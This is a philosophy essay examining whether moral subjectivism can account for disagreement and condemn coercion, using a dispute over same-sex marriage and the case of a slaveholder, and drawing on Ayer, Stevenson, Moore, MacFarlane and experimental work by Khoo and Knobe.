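# Moral Subjectivism, Coercion and Same-Sex Marriage: Can an Ethics of Taste Condemn Force?

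## What moral subjectivism says and the two charges against it

Moral subjectivism is the view that moral judgements depend on people's attitudes. In its bluntest form, it makes right and wrong matters of individual taste. The rival view, moral realism, is that some moral judgements are true and that their truth is stance-independent, or objective, meaning that they hold whatever anyone thinks or feels. Richard Joyce uses a diamond to illustrate the contrast in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*. The diamond consists of carbon whatever we believe, and we could all be mistaken about that, but it is worth $1,000 only because of what we think it is worth. If everyone thought it worth more, it would be. Subjectivists think the wrongness of slavery depends on people's attitudes in the same way that the diamond's price does.

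Critics say that moral subjectivism leaves no way to resolve moral disagreements. They also say that subjectivists who condemn slavery, or coercion of any kind, must be relying on an objective standard while denying that there is one. Two imaginary cases help to test both charges. In the first, Ana supports legal same-sex marriage and Ben opposes it. Each accuses the other of forcing a private preference on everyone else, and they have to go on living in the same country. In the second, a slaveholder owns people, approves of owning them and feels no guilt. Almost everyone now wants to condemn him without having to qualify the judgment as a personal opinion.

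### One sentence, five readings

Suppose Ana says "slavery is wrong". Philosophers disagree about what she has just done.

| View | What Ana does | Can her sentence be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | States a fact about slavery that holds whatever anyone feels | Yes, and it would stay true if everybody approved of slavery |
| Speaker subjectivism | Reports that she disapproves of slavery | Yes, if she does disapprove |
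| Expressivism | Voices her disapproval, roughly "Slavery!" in a tone of horror | No, or only in a thin sense |
| Error theory | Tries to state the fact that realists believe in | No, because there are no such facts |
| Cultural relativism | States something true or false relative to a culture's norms | Yes, for some cultures and not for others |

Speaker subjectivism and expressivism look alike, but speaker subjectivists liken moral sentences to reports of a state of mind, such as "I am in pain," which may be false. Expressivists liken them to a yelp, which voices the same state but is neither true nor false.

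Error theorists agree with realists about what Ana means, but think her claim is untrue. Joyce compares them to atheists, who take "God loves you" as a real assertion but think nothing in the world makes it true. An error theorist therefore denies that slavery is wrong, but also denies that it is permissible, since permissibility would be another moral fact.

Cultural relativism concerns whether moral judgements are valid across cultures, while subjectivism concerns whether they depend on attitudes. Tilley (2000), in *Cultural Relativism*, defines relativism as the thesis that some moral judgements are valid for each culture but none is valid for all of them. Its opposite is absolutism, not realism. Someone who believes it is a fact about the universe that different castes have different duties is both a relativist and a realist. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that right and wrong depend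 on how an all-knowing, disinterested and dispassionate observer would respond, which ties morality to attitudes but still gives everybody the same morality.

Writers also disagree about which views the word "subjectivism" covers. Joyce reserves it for speaker subjectivism and calls the wider family "non-objectivism". Woods (2018), in *Footing the Cost (Of Normative Subjectivism)*, counts some expressivists as subjectivists too. The wider use suits the two charges because critics bring them against both speaker subjectivists and expressivists.

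A judgement is subjective if it depends on somebody's attitude towards the very thing being judged. Dependence on a state of mind is not enough, so a utilitarian who condemns slavery for the misery it causes is not a subjectivist, even though misery is a state of mind. The dependence on attitude can be tight or loose. On the tightest version that Joyce lists, a thing is good if and only if Mary approves of it, which makes goodness purely a matter of taste. On a looser version, it is good if and only if she would approve of it in certain circumstances. Mary can then be wrong, since she may approve of a plantation only because she has never seen one. On the loosest version, a thing is good if and only if it merits her approval, which raises the same question again, whether merit depends on somebody's attitude.

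Joyce adds that no professional philosopher holds the bluntest version, on which choosing a morality would be like choosing an ice-cream flavour. That is nearly right, but Jesse Prinz defends a view with much the same structure, though it rests on sentiments, which are steadier than whims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), he argues that an act is wrong if and only if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval towards it, so "X is right" and "X is wrong" can both be true when different people say them. The blunt version is still the better one to test, because it has the least to draw on in answering the two charges, and more refined versions can usually give any answer it can.

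### From Hume to the ethics textbook

David Hume gave the classic argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740). He wrote that you can examine a wilful murder in every light without finding the vice in it as a matter of fact. You find it only when you look "into your own breast" and discover a sentiment of disapproval. Edward Westermarck, a social scientist, brought anthropology to the debate in works of 1906–8 and 1932. He defended both the empirical claim that societies differ deeply over morals and the philosophical claim that moral truth is relative. Some writers class him with the cultural relativists for that reason, though Tilley maintains that he was a subjectivist.

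A. J. Ayer went further in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He argued that "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing true or false, and amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a special tone of disapproval. Joyce points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that this translation omits the word "wrong", so there is no longer a question of what sort of thing wrongness is.

Many students now meet subjectivism in James Rachels's textbook *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*, which uses homosexuality as its example. The ninth edition (2018) starts with the 2001 New York mayoral race, in which every Democratic and Republican candidate marched in the Gay Pride parade, and with Gallup's polls. The share of Americans who thought gay relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 63% in 2017, while the share who thought them wrong fell from 53% to 33%. Rachels introduces subjectivism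 by suggesting that a reader, instead of siding with either camp, might conclude that people just feel differently and nobody is right. He then imagines a dispute between Matt Foreman, who directed a gay rights organisation, and Mike Pence, who had spoken against gay marriage in Congress. He objects that if each man only reports his own attitude, they do not disagree. A set of college lecture notes on the chapter, *Rachels, Ch. 3, Subjectivism*, adds the objection that people who only report their own attitudes can never be mistaken about morals if they are sincere.

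Rachels argues that subjectivists overlook the possibility that a moral judgement is true when better reasons support it than support its rivals. Values would then be neither objects like planets nor mere feelings. In the eighth edition of *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* he applies this to same-sex relations, and the reason he puts first is that gay people are pursuing the only kind of life that can make them happy. A subjectivist will ask why that should count as a reason for someone who does not care whether gay people are happy.

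In his textbook, Rachels tells students that on this theory there is no such thing as right or wrong, and he treats nihilism as central to it. That description fits error theory but not speaker subjectivism, on which "slavery is wrong" is true when anyone who disapproves of slavery says it. Rachels seems to have distinguished subjectivism from nihilism more carefully elsewhere. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Subjectivism by James Rachels* (2009), a summary of an essay he wrote for a companion to ethics, a subjectivist can sincerely call something good but a nihilist cannot.

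### A theory of moral talk is not a moral code

Subjectivism is a theory of what moral judgements are. It contains no list of right and wrong acts, so an abolitionist and a slaveholder can both accept it. Critics often draw a moral verdict from the theory. For a nihilist, Rachels writes, "Hitler's opinion is just as good as yours", and he treats subjectivism as open to the same complaint. But "just as good" ranks opinions, and on a subjectivist theory that ranking also rests on attitudes. A subjectivist who loathes Hitler's opinions ranks them at the bottom. She gives up only the claim that they rank there independently of anyone's attitudes. If there is no objective ranking, his opinions are not objectively equal to anyone else's either.

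Discussions of relativism can slide in a similar way between two views about whose standards count. Under agent relativism, an act is right or wrong by the standards of the person who does it; under appraiser relativism, by the standards of the person who judges it. The terms go back to a 1976 paper by David Lyons. Tilley states both views in terms of a culture's norms, while the individual versions use one person's standards instead. Speaker subjectivism is closely related to the individual version of appraiser relativism.

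If agent relativism is true, the slaveholder does nothing wrong by owning people, since he lives by his own standards, and Ana has to agree. If appraiser relativism is true, Ana judges him by her standards, and his opinion of slavery is irrelevant. So the familiar complaint "on your view slavery was right for the slaveholder" applies only to agent relativism.

Appraiser relativists have a different problem, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, “Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence”* explains with an example. Alice judges Claudia's abortion wrong, and Barbara judges it not wrong. Each judges by her own group's norms, so both judgements are valid, although they seem to contradict each other. Agent relativists mostly avoid this problem because they hold that only the norms of Claudia's group matter, but it returns if Claudia belongs to two groups whose norms conflict.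 Critics who make both charges against the same opponent have usually not asked which view that opponent holds.

Agent relativism also belongs to a different part of ethics from speaker subjectivism. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman separates the thesis that different people are subject to different ultimate moral demands from theses about what moral judgements mean and what makes them true. Agent relativism is a thesis about the demands. Sepielli makes a related point in *How Relativism Got Meta* by comparing utilitarians, who think well-being determines what is right, with relativists, who think people's opinions do. On this reading, relativism is a moral theory that competes with utilitarianism. Ana can be a speaker subjectivist and still reject agent relativism, because she disapproves of owning slaves even when the owner has a clear conscience.

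### Coercion and condemnation

To coerce people is to make them act, or keep them from acting, by force or the threat of a penalty. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes these two means: a jailer who locks a door controls the prisoner's body, while a robber who says "your money or your life" puts the victim in a position where he has to act. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still shapes the subject, concentrated on threats. In the simplified version of his account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q out of doing A when P, aiming to stop Q, credibly tells Q that doing A will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive, and Q holds back partly for that reason. Mere disapproval is not coercion in this sense, so Ben coerces nobody by frowning at a wedding. John Stuart Mill used the word more broadly, writing of "the moral coercion of public opinion".

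Philosophers disagree about whether an act must be wrong to count as coercion. On a moralised definition, "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive but "do your job or I will fire you" is not. A non-moralised definition counts the police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" along with the robber's threat. The choice matters in one of Nozick's examples, where an owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does A. The proposal is an offer when compared with what usually happens, but a threat when compared with what morality requires. Subjectivists who use the moralised definition have therefore made a moral judgement before their argument starts, and "coercion is wrong" becomes nearly true by definition. The plain definition, force or the threat of a penalty, leaves open whether coercion is wrong, since it covers jailing a kidnapper as well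 as the kidnapping itself.

To condemn an act is to judge it wrong and oppose it, whoever does it and whether or not that person approves of it. Condemnation goes beyond dislike, since a person can dislike opera without minding that others go. Condemnation and force can also occur separately. Ben can condemn same-sex marriage all his life without trying to stop one, and a health officer can quarantine a family whom nobody condemns.

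### The two charges, stated exactly

Suppose Ana and Ben accept all the same facts about same-sex couples, their children and the history of marriage, and neither has made an error in reasoning. If moral judgements rest on attitudes, and their basic attitudes differ, then nothing that both must accept favours either of them. On the relativistic version, as Joyce describes it, the act is right relative to one person and wrong relative to another, "and that's all there is to it". The charge about disagreement is therefore that no argument could show either of them to be mistaken. This differs from the objection that Foreman and Pence illustrate, that subjectivists cannot disagree at all. It also does not imply that the dispute will never end, since people change their attitudes or lose a vote.

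Realists have less of an advantage here than they may suppose. If moral facts do not depend on us, we might all be wrong about them, and Joyce observes that realism does not guarantee that anyone can discover them. A realist can say that Ana or Ben is mistaken, but needs a further argument to show which.

The charge about condemnation runs like this:

1. To condemn the slaveholder is to judge that he acts wrongly even though he approves of what he does.
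2. A judgement that holds even though he approves is one that holds whatever anyone's attitudes are.
3. Subjectivists deny that any moral judgement holds whatever anyone's attitudes are.
4. So subjectivists who condemn the slaveholder rely on a kind of judgement whose existence they deny.

Such a judgement would be a smuggled standard. Someone smuggles in a standard when their argument relies on a premise that must hold regardless of anyone's attitudes, but their theory allows no such premises.

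Step 2 confuses the range of conduct an attitude covers with the source of the judgement's authority. Dasgupta illustrates subjectivity with asparagus, which some people find tasty and others disgusting. People who hate asparagus usually mind only having to eat it themselves. Ana's hatred of slavery, by contrast, is directed at anyone's owning anyone, in any century. Her attitude covers the slaveholder's conduct whatever he feels, but on a subjectivist theory her judgement still depends on what she feels.

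Woods gives this distinction a precise form. Let *c* stand for a circumstance, meaning the non-moral facts of some place and time, and *n* for a system of norms. Write *n*<sub>*c*</sub> for the norms to which circumstance *c* gives rise, and read "⊨" as "makes true". A judgement φ has evaluative universality when it holds in every situation by our own norms:

for every *c*′, ⟨*c*′, *n*⟩ ⊨ φ

It has ontic universality when it holds in every situation by the norms found there:

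for every *c*′, ⟨*c*′, *n*<sub>*c*′</sub>⟩ ⊨ φ

Ana's norms forbid owning another person, even in a slaveholding society whose own norms permit it. Her judgement can therefore have evaluative universality without ontic universality, and a subjectivist has to give up only the ontic kind. Woods concludes that members of one community can correctly condemn another community's practice even if nobody in that other community could. However, he is writing about shared conventions, not one person's taste, and he grants that some subjectivist theories do not allow such judgements. Under agent relativism, for example, Ana cannot apply her norms to the slaveholder.

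This distinction lets us test whether a subjectivist has smuggled a standard into an argument. We replace each moral premise with the attitude behind it, on the subjectivist's own theory, and see whether the conclusion still follows. "I am against anyone's owning people; he owns people; so I am against what he does" passes, and it does not need the slaveholder's agreement. "Slavery is wrong, so even by his own standards the slaveholder ought to stop" fails, because Ana's attitudes don't determine what his standards require. The result for "Every taste deserves equal weight, so Ben must not impose his on Ana" depends on what the speaker means. If the speaker is voicing a fondness for equal treatment, the argument is honest, but it gives Ben no reason to accept its conclusion if he doesn't share that fondness. If the speaker means that Ben has to accept the premise whether or not anyone cares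 about equality, the speaker has smuggled in a standard.

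## How people can disagree if each states an attitude

Ana says that same-sex marriage is right, Ben says "No, it isn't", and he seems to have contradicted her. G. E. Moore, a realist who thought goodness distinct from anything that science studies, argued in *Ethics* (1912) that subjectivists cannot account for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), the only subjectivism he seems to have known at the time was the kind on which moral judgements report psychological facts. Applied to Ana and Ben, his objection runs:

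1. When Ana says "same-sex marriage is right", she says only that she approves of it.
2. When Ben says "it is not right", he says only that he does not approve of it.
3. Both statements can be true together, and in fact both are.
4. So Ben has not denied anything that Ana said.
5. But people who say such things to each other sometimes do deny what the other has said.
6. So at least one of them means something other than step 1 or step 2 allows.

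Moore compared the pair to two people, one who likes sugar and one who does not. Nobody would call that a difference of opinion. The first four steps are hard to dispute, and the argument depends on step 5, which Moore regarded as a plain fact about what people think when they call an act right or wrong.

Replacing "I" with "we" moves the problem from individuals to communities. Charles Stevenson asked in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) how people from different communities could disagree if "good" meant "desired by my community". A subtler version treats the judgement as being about whatever standard the people in a conversation share. In *Relativism and Disagreement* (2006), John MacFarlane grants that this allows for disagreement within a conversation but points out that people also disagree across conversations. When he was ten, he used to say that fish sticks were delicious.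 He now says they are not, and he takes himself to disagree with his younger self, although the two never talk. The subtler version has the same trouble explaining how Ana can disagree with a slaveholder who died in 1850.

A related objection is that speaker subjectivism makes sincere people infallible about morals. Stevenson argued that if "good" means "desired by me", as Thomas Hobbes defined it, anyone could prove a moral judgement conclusively by showing that he had made no introspective error.

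The problem is clearest when people change their minds. Max Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, imagines believing on Monday that Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, and also that he prefers Matisse. After spending Tuesday looking at pictures, he thinks on Wednesday that the first belief was false and the second true. That would be impossible if the two beliefs were the same. Some of the Americans behind the shift in Gallup's polls on gay relations presumably had a similar change of mind. They would say "I was wrong about gay people", but speaker subjectivism implies that they were not wrong, since they did disapprove at the time.

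Subjectivists can answer the infallibility objection and still face Moore's. Suppose "X is wrong" means "I would disapprove of X if I knew all the relevant facts". Ben can now be mistaken, because he may not know how he would feel if he knew more. But if Ana would still approve after learning all the relevant facts and Ben would still disapprove, both again speak truly and neither contradicts the other.

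### Why "wrong" does not behave like "I" or "here"

According to speaker subjectivism, "wrong" contains a hidden "I". Words such as "I" and "here", which philosophers call indexicals, refer to different things depending on who uses them and where. In *Moral Subjectivism*, a post replying to a blogger who had defended the report view, Brian Weatherson (2003) tested whether "wrong" follows the same rules. His examples involve a Mr Bigot, who says "Homosexuality is wrong."

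Weatherson can report this by saying "Mr Bigot said that homosexuality is wrong", and the report is obviously accurate. But an indexical such as "I" inside such a report normally takes its meaning from the person reporting. If I tell you "You said I am an idiot", "I" refers to me, not you. So if "wrong" contained a hidden "I", Weatherson's report would mean that Mr Bigot said Weatherson disapproves of homosexuality, which Mr Bigot did not say.

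Weatherson credits a related test to Ernest Lepore and Herman Cappelen. If speaker subjectivism is correct, someone who does not share Mr Bigot's disapproval can truthfully say that his remark was true and that homosexuality is not wrong, but English speakers hear this as a contradiction.

Another test, from Jason Stanley, concerns words that a speaker leaves out. Jack points at the Savoy and says "I live there", and Jill points at the Ritz and says "So do I". Jill has said that she lives at the Savoy, even though she is pointing at the Ritz. Suppose Weatherson says that murder is wrong and Mr Bigot adds "So is homosexuality". If "wrong" worked like "there", Mr Bigot would have said that Weatherson disapproves of homosexuality.

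Readers of the post replied that talk about food passes the same tests, even though subjectivism about food seems obviously right. Chris Bertram noted that he could report "Brian said that oysters are yukky" while finding them delicious himself. Weatherson answered that food words are not indexicals either. "Everyone went to Bar Italia and had the most delicious item on the menu" seems to entail that they all ate the same dish. But "everyone went to a local ball park and cheered for the home team" can be true even if they cheered for different teams. He soon had doubts about "delicious" and wrote that there might be some evidence for subjectivism about taste talk.

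The exchange creates a problem for speaker subjectivists even about taste. If "delicious" depends on the speaker's palate but doesn't behave like "I", then a word can depend on attitudes without containing a hidden pronoun. That would help subjectivism in the wide sense, but it would also remove the main reason for thinking that "wrong" means "I disapprove". Weatherson said that none of his objections applies to expressivism, since expressivists do not think that moral sentences report anything about the speaker.

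### Clashing attitudes

Stevenson accepted that a definition of "good" must leave room for people to disagree, but denied that they have to contradict each other to do so. Two people disagree in belief when one believes something and the other disbelieves it. They disagree in interest, which he later called disagreement in attitude, when one favours a thing, the other disfavours it, and "neither is content to let the other's interest remain unchanged". In his example, one friend wants to spend the evening at the cinema and mentions that Garbo is at the Bijou. The other wants to go to the symphony and replies that Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme. They may agree on every fact about both events and still disagree about where to go.

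Moral words, on this account, are tools for such quarrels. A munitions maker who declares that war is good is trying to get other people to approve of it. If he were only telling them that he approves, he would not need to insist so strongly, because they would believe him at once. Stevenson wrote that his view differs from the older theories as irrigating a desert differs from describing one. "Good" suits this purpose because of its emotive meaning, which is a tendency, acquired through the word's history, to produce feelings. "Old maid" and "elderly spinster" refer to the same women, but only "old maid" is likely to offend. A moral dispute also involves stronger feelings than a dispute over the cinema, because people who morally approve of something are indignant or shocked, not merely disappointed, when it does badly.

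Ana and Ben fit this description well. She favours legal same-sex marriage, he is against it, and neither is willing to leave the other's view alone. The law cannot satisfy them both. That is a real conflict, and it needs no objective fact about marriage. (How far evidence can end it is a further question, since some clashes of attitude rest on false beliefs and others don't.)

Speaker subjectivists can borrow the idea, because people who report their attitudes also have them. The blogger travistalks does this in *Objections To Subjectivism Are Terrible*, where he describes telling a friend that he personally preferred smaller noodles. The friend answered "I agree, that's why I like rotini", meaning that he shared the preference, not that travistalks had reported it correctly. If people can agree in this way with an explicit report of a taste, they can presumably disagree with one too.

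That answers the charge that speaker subjectivists must think Ana and Ben agree, but it leaves part of Moore's evidence unexplained. When Ana makes a moral claim about same-sex marriage, Ben can reply "That's false". If she had said explicitly that she approves of it, he could say that he felt differently, but "That's false" would accuse her of misdescribing herself. MacFarlane makes the same observation about someone who says explicitly that apples taste good to her. Stevenson's picture of two people each trying to change the other's attitude also fits Ana and Ben better than it fits Ana and the dead slaveholder, whom nobody can now persuade. She can still oppose what he favoured, and perhaps that is enough for disagreement, but then they disagree only in having opposed attitudes, without any attempt at influence.

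### Moral words inside "if"

Expressivists can take over Stevenson's account of the clash and drop the idea that Ana is reporting anything. Her sentence voices an attitude, and Ben's voices an opposed one. They then have to explain how moral sentences can figure in arguments, a difficulty that philosophers call the Frege–Geach problem after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. Suppose Ana reasons:

1. Owning people is wrong.
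2. If owning people is wrong, then helping an owner recapture a runaway is wrong.
3. So helping an owner recapture a runaway is wrong.

The argument is valid because nobody can consistently accept the premises and reject the conclusion. On the expressivist account, "owning people is wrong" expresses disapproval of owning people in premise 1, but not in premise 2. A slaveholder who wholly approves of slavery could still accept premise 2 ("*if* it were wrong, then helping would be wrong too"). So the words seem to mean different things in the two premises, and an argument whose key phrase changes meaning is not valid. For example, "He is at the bank; if he is at the bank, he is beside the river; so he is beside the river" is invalid if the first "bank" means a place that lends money and the second means a riverbank.

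Speaker subjectivists avoid this difficulty but face another. They read premise 2 as "If I disapprove of owning people, then I disapprove of helping an owner recapture a runaway". This makes the argument valid, but premise 2 now describes only Ana's own attitudes, and she could establish it by observing herself without ever thinking about runaways.

Simon Blackburn, a leading expressivist, tried to rebuild logic for attitudes. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), he treated a premise such as 2 as voicing an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. Ana disapproves of being against slave-owning but not against helping slave-owners. If she accepts premise 1 but not the conclusion, she has the combination she disapproves of. Critics reply that she then falls short of her own ideals but does not contradict herself. Jimmy Doyle, commenting on Weatherson's post, called the Frege–Geach objection fatal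 to all views of this kind, and Weatherson thought versions of it "still pretty telling". Expressivists need a logic of attitudes to explain why Ben's "not" makes his sentence the negation of Ana's, though even a complete success would show only that they can reproduce the logic everyone already uses.

### Truth relative to a taste

Kölbel and MacFarlane try to show how people who disagree about a matter of taste can contradict each other while the matter remains one of taste. They start from what Kölbel calls faultless disagreement, in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Suppose Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, Felicity thinks the reverse, and both know the paintings well. Kölbel believes most people would say that the two women disagree and that neither is at fault. He does not claim that every dispute about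 taste is faultless, since someone who has forgotten what an actress looked like can be mistaken about whether she was prettier than another.

A short proof seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible. Let Olivia believe *p* and Felicity believe not-*p*.

- If *p*, then what Felicity believes is not true, so she has made a mistake.
- If not-*p*, then what Olivia believes is not true, so she has made a mistake.
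- Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

The proof depends on the assumptions that "it is true that *p*" is equivalent to *p* and that believing something untrue is a mistake. Realists accept the conclusion, though some soften it by adding that the mistaken person may have done nothing she should have avoided. Kölbel finds that puzzling because it means a thinker can know all the evidence, reason flawlessly and still believe something false about which painter is better.

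He thinks expressivists do no better. A. J. Ayer wrote that it is impossible to dispute about questions of value, so his version allows no disagreement about them, faultless or otherwise. An expressivist who rebuilds logic as Blackburn did will accept that if not-*p*, it is a mistake to judge that *p*, and the proof then still works without the word "true". Blackburn might not mind, since an expressivist who opposes slavery will gladly say that the slaveholder is mistaken, and will add that saying so also expresses an attitude.

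Kölbel's own solution changes the assumption about mistakes. On his view, a proposition is true or false only relative to a perspective, roughly a person's standard of taste, and people are mistaken when they believe something that is not true in their own perspective. "Matisse is better" can be true in Olivia's perspective and false in Felicity's, so Olivia can believe it and Felicity can believe its negation without either being mistaken. Unlike speaker subjectivism, this does not turn Olivia's belief about Matisse into a belief about herself.

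MacFarlane saw that this is not yet enough for disagreement. Take the proposition that Joe is sitting, which may be true at one time and false at another. If you assert it at 2 p.m. and I deny it at 3 p.m., we have accepted and rejected the same proposition, but we have not disagreed, because both of us may be right. If each person's judgement answers only to that person's own taste, then two people who differ over apples are in the same position. MacFarlane therefore lets the standard come from whoever is assessing the judgement. Write *w* for the world in which a person makes a judgement and *s* for the assessor's standard of taste. Then:

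accepting *p* is accurate, as assessed by someone with standard *s*, if and only if *p* is true at ⟨*w*, *s*⟩

and rejecting *p* is accurate if and only if *p* is false there. No proposition is both true and false at the same pair, so whoever does the assessing will find that the two cannot both be accurate. In comments on Baghramian and Coliva's *Relativism* he adds that both parties can accept this, even though they disagree about which of them is the accurate one. He thinks this makes for a stronger clash than two states of mind that one person could not hold together.

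MacFarlane's paper is about what is delicious, funny or likely, not about morals. If we extend its account to Ana and Ben, each asserts what the other denies, and each can properly say "That's false". When Ben challenges Ana, she defends her claim by her standards, and he finds the defence worthless by his. They continue "until the game gets boring". MacFarlane suggests that people argue this way because controversy is uncomfortable, and the discomfort leads them towards a shared standard.

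This account explains the words better than Stevenson's does, but it fits the slaveholder's case badly. If slavery is permissible by his standards, Ana has to say that his belief is false and also, by Kölbel's rule, that he would be making a mistake if he gave it up. People may be happy to talk like that about Matisse, but few abolitionists would say it about slavery.

Philosophers disagree about whether disputes about taste even look faultless. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* lists Kölbel and several others who think they do, and roughly as many who think they don't. In *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, James Dreier (2009) argues that neither of the two alternatives to the hidden-pronoun view accounts for disagreement as it is supposed to.

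### Must one of them be wrong?

Most of these arguments assume that when two people disagree about morals, ordinary speakers think at least one of them must be incorrect. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe tested this assumption in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* (2018). Participants read about Dylan, who buys an expensive knife and tries it out by stabbing a random passerby. Sam says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong. Jim overhears and says "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." Some participants read that Sam was Jim's classmate, while others read a version with a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial in Sam's place.

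Each participant then rated one statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Some rated whether at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect. The rest rated whether the two disagreed, either directly (in the second experiment) or by rating whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "No" (in the first and third). The third experiment used only extraterrestrials and added a factual dispute over whether Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter.

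| Experiment | Who disputes Jim's claim | "One must be incorrect" | They disagree | *p*-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (248 people) | Classmate | 5.1 | 5.6 | .24 |
| | Amazonian | 4.4 | 5.0 | .10 |
| | Extraterrestrial | 3.8 | 5.4 | below .001 |
| 2 (521 people) | Classmate | 5.4 | 6.0 | .02 |
| | Amazonian | 4.7 | 5.8 | .001 |
| | Extraterrestrial | 4.2 | 5.8 | below .001 |
| 3 (299 people) | Extraterrestrial, on Dylan | 3.7 | 5.1 | below .001 |
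| | Extraterrestrial, on Napoleon | 5.2 | 5.6 | .18 |

People still saw disagreement however alien the speaker was, but they became less sure that anyone had to be incorrect. They did not separate disagreement from error in this way when the claim was about Napoleon. Khoo and Knobe conclude that a theory should allow for moral disagreements in which neither side says anything false. They take the results as evidence against realist accounts of moral language, and equally against expressivists who adopt an undemanding notion of truth to match the realists' predictions.

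The results support subjectivism less than that conclusion may suggest. The averages for extraterrestrials were close to 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants were divided or unsure and did not clearly hold that both could be right. Ana and Ben are more like the classmates, for whom the averages of 5.1 and 5.4 mean that most participants leaned towards thinking one classmate must be incorrect. Travistalks cites the experiments in his defence, but he concedes that it would be "a cause for concern" if people who disagree about abortion thought that one side must have a false belief. The classmate results are some evidence that they do.

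The method also has limits. The participants were online volunteers, mostly men, and since each answered only one question, the data do not show that any individual held both opinions at once. The only moral case was a random stabbing, which hardly anyone is torn about. Khoo and Knobe considered whether participants might have taken "incorrect" to mean "unjustified". That seems unlikely, because in earlier work they cite, people called a claim incorrect when it was false, even though the speaker had good reason to make it. They also stress that they were studying what moral words mean, and that their participants might be mistaken about morality itself.

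Khoo and Knobe's own explanation resembles Stevenson's. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", she has rejected a proposal, and neither has said anything true or false. Khoo and Knobe think assertions are also proposals about what the people in a conversation should jointly accept. Jim proposes norms that forbid what Dylan did, and Sam proposes norms that don't. The people in a conversation can't jointly accept both, even if each man's statement is true by the norms of his own culture. Khoo and Knobe suggest extending this to people who never meet by counting them as disagreeing if one is disposed to reject what the other would say, which would include Ana and the slaveholder of 1850.

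Later work has taken up their question of when two claims cannot both be true. *Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* compares moral sentences with "January is a winter month", which someone in London can truly assert and someone in Sydney can truly deny. Moral words might vary in that way without implicitly referring to the speaker. But the experiments give speaker subjectivists little help with disputes between neighbours.

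### What Moore's objection defeats

Moore allowed that people may call an act wrong only when, and only because, they have a certain feeling about it, but he argued that they are not *saying* that they have it. His argument is therefore an objection to speaker subjectivism as an account of what moral sentences mean, and together with the infallibility objection and Weatherson's tests it is a strong one. A speaker subjectivist could still propose that we start using "wrong" to mean "I disapprove of it". Weatherson answers that this changes the subject. In the same way, the fact that many young women take part in occult rituals does not vindicate the belief in witches. He thought a subjectivist would do better to become an error theorist.

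Subjectivism in the wider sense survives, and its defenders have even appealed to disagreement themselves. In *Disagreement and the Semantics*, David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) examine R. M. Hare's example of a missionary and a cannibal who call very different things good. Hare inferred from their disagreement, as Moore might have, that they mean the same thing by "good", and concluded that they share the attitude the word expresses. Plunkett and Sundell question whether genuine disagreement implies shared meaning.

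Expressivists and relativists about truth can both say that Ana and Ben disagree. Neither can say that Ben is mistaken by a standard that binds him whatever he feels. Demanding such a standard means demanding realism, which needs an argument beyond the fact that people disagree. David Enoch thinks the way moral disagreement feels provides one. Moore wavered when he encountered Stevenson's theory late in life. In 1942 he conceded that it had as good a claim to be true as his own, but he soon returned to his old view and said he could not imagine what had induced him to consider giving it up.

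## What argument can settle when morality rests on attitudes

Ana and Ben can disagree, then, without an objective standard, but they still need to know whether arguing is worthwhile. People rarely argue for long about whether coriander tastes good, and critics suspect that moral arguments would be just as pointless if morality rested on attitudes.

In *Language, Truth and Logic*, Ayer admitted that Moore's objection to speaker subjectivism also applies to his own theory, but he denied that people ever dispute about questions of value. When we argue with someone about an act, he wrote, we try to show that they have misread the agent's motive, misjudged the effects or missed some special circumstance, not that they have the wrong feeling about a situation they have understood correctly. We expect them to share our attitude once they accept the facts, and they usually do, because most of the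 people we argue with had the same moral education as we did.

Ayer also left room for arguments about consistency. If someone disapproves of every act of a certain type, we can show him that a particular act belongs to that type, so he must disapprove of it too. But Ayer thought we cannot argue for the general disapproval itself. When an opponent grants every fact and still disagrees, we say that his moral sense is distorted or undeveloped. According to Ayer, that means only that his values differ from ours, and we "finally resort to mere abuse". He challenged anyone who doubted this to construct even an imaginary argument about value that did not reduce to one about logic or fact.

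Ayer's theory doesn't oblige anyone to be consistent whatever he feels, and the demand for consistency doesn't need such an obligation, though the word "must" may suggest one. A man who is against all acts of a type but in favour of one of them wants things that cannot all happen. Most people who notice this about themselves want to resolve it. Someone who doesn't mind the conflict is harder to argue with on any theory, including Ayer's.

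### Ana and Ben argue

Suppose Ben opposes same-sex marriage because he thinks children do worse with two mothers or two fathers. Ana can check that belief against evidence. *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* cites the U.S. National Longitudinal Lesbian Family Study, which has followed a group of mothers since the 1980s. Their teenage children had fewer behavioural problems than their peers and tended to do better socially and academically. Ben can fairly reply that these mothers volunteered for the study and may be unusually devoted parents. Deni Mazrekaj and colleagues avoided that problem in *School Outcomes of Children Raised by Same-Sex Parents* (2020) by using Dutch administrative records. These covered 2,971 children of same-sex couples and more than a million other children. The children raised by same-sex couples from birth did better at school than the rest.

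If Ben was worried about children, his opposition should now weaken, but it may not. Allan explains in *A Defence of Emotivism* that, on Stevenson's view, we use reasoning to change beliefs in the hope that attitudes will follow, but no strict logical connection guarantees that they will. If Ben's opposition doesn't weaken, Ana has learned that it did not depend on how the children fared.

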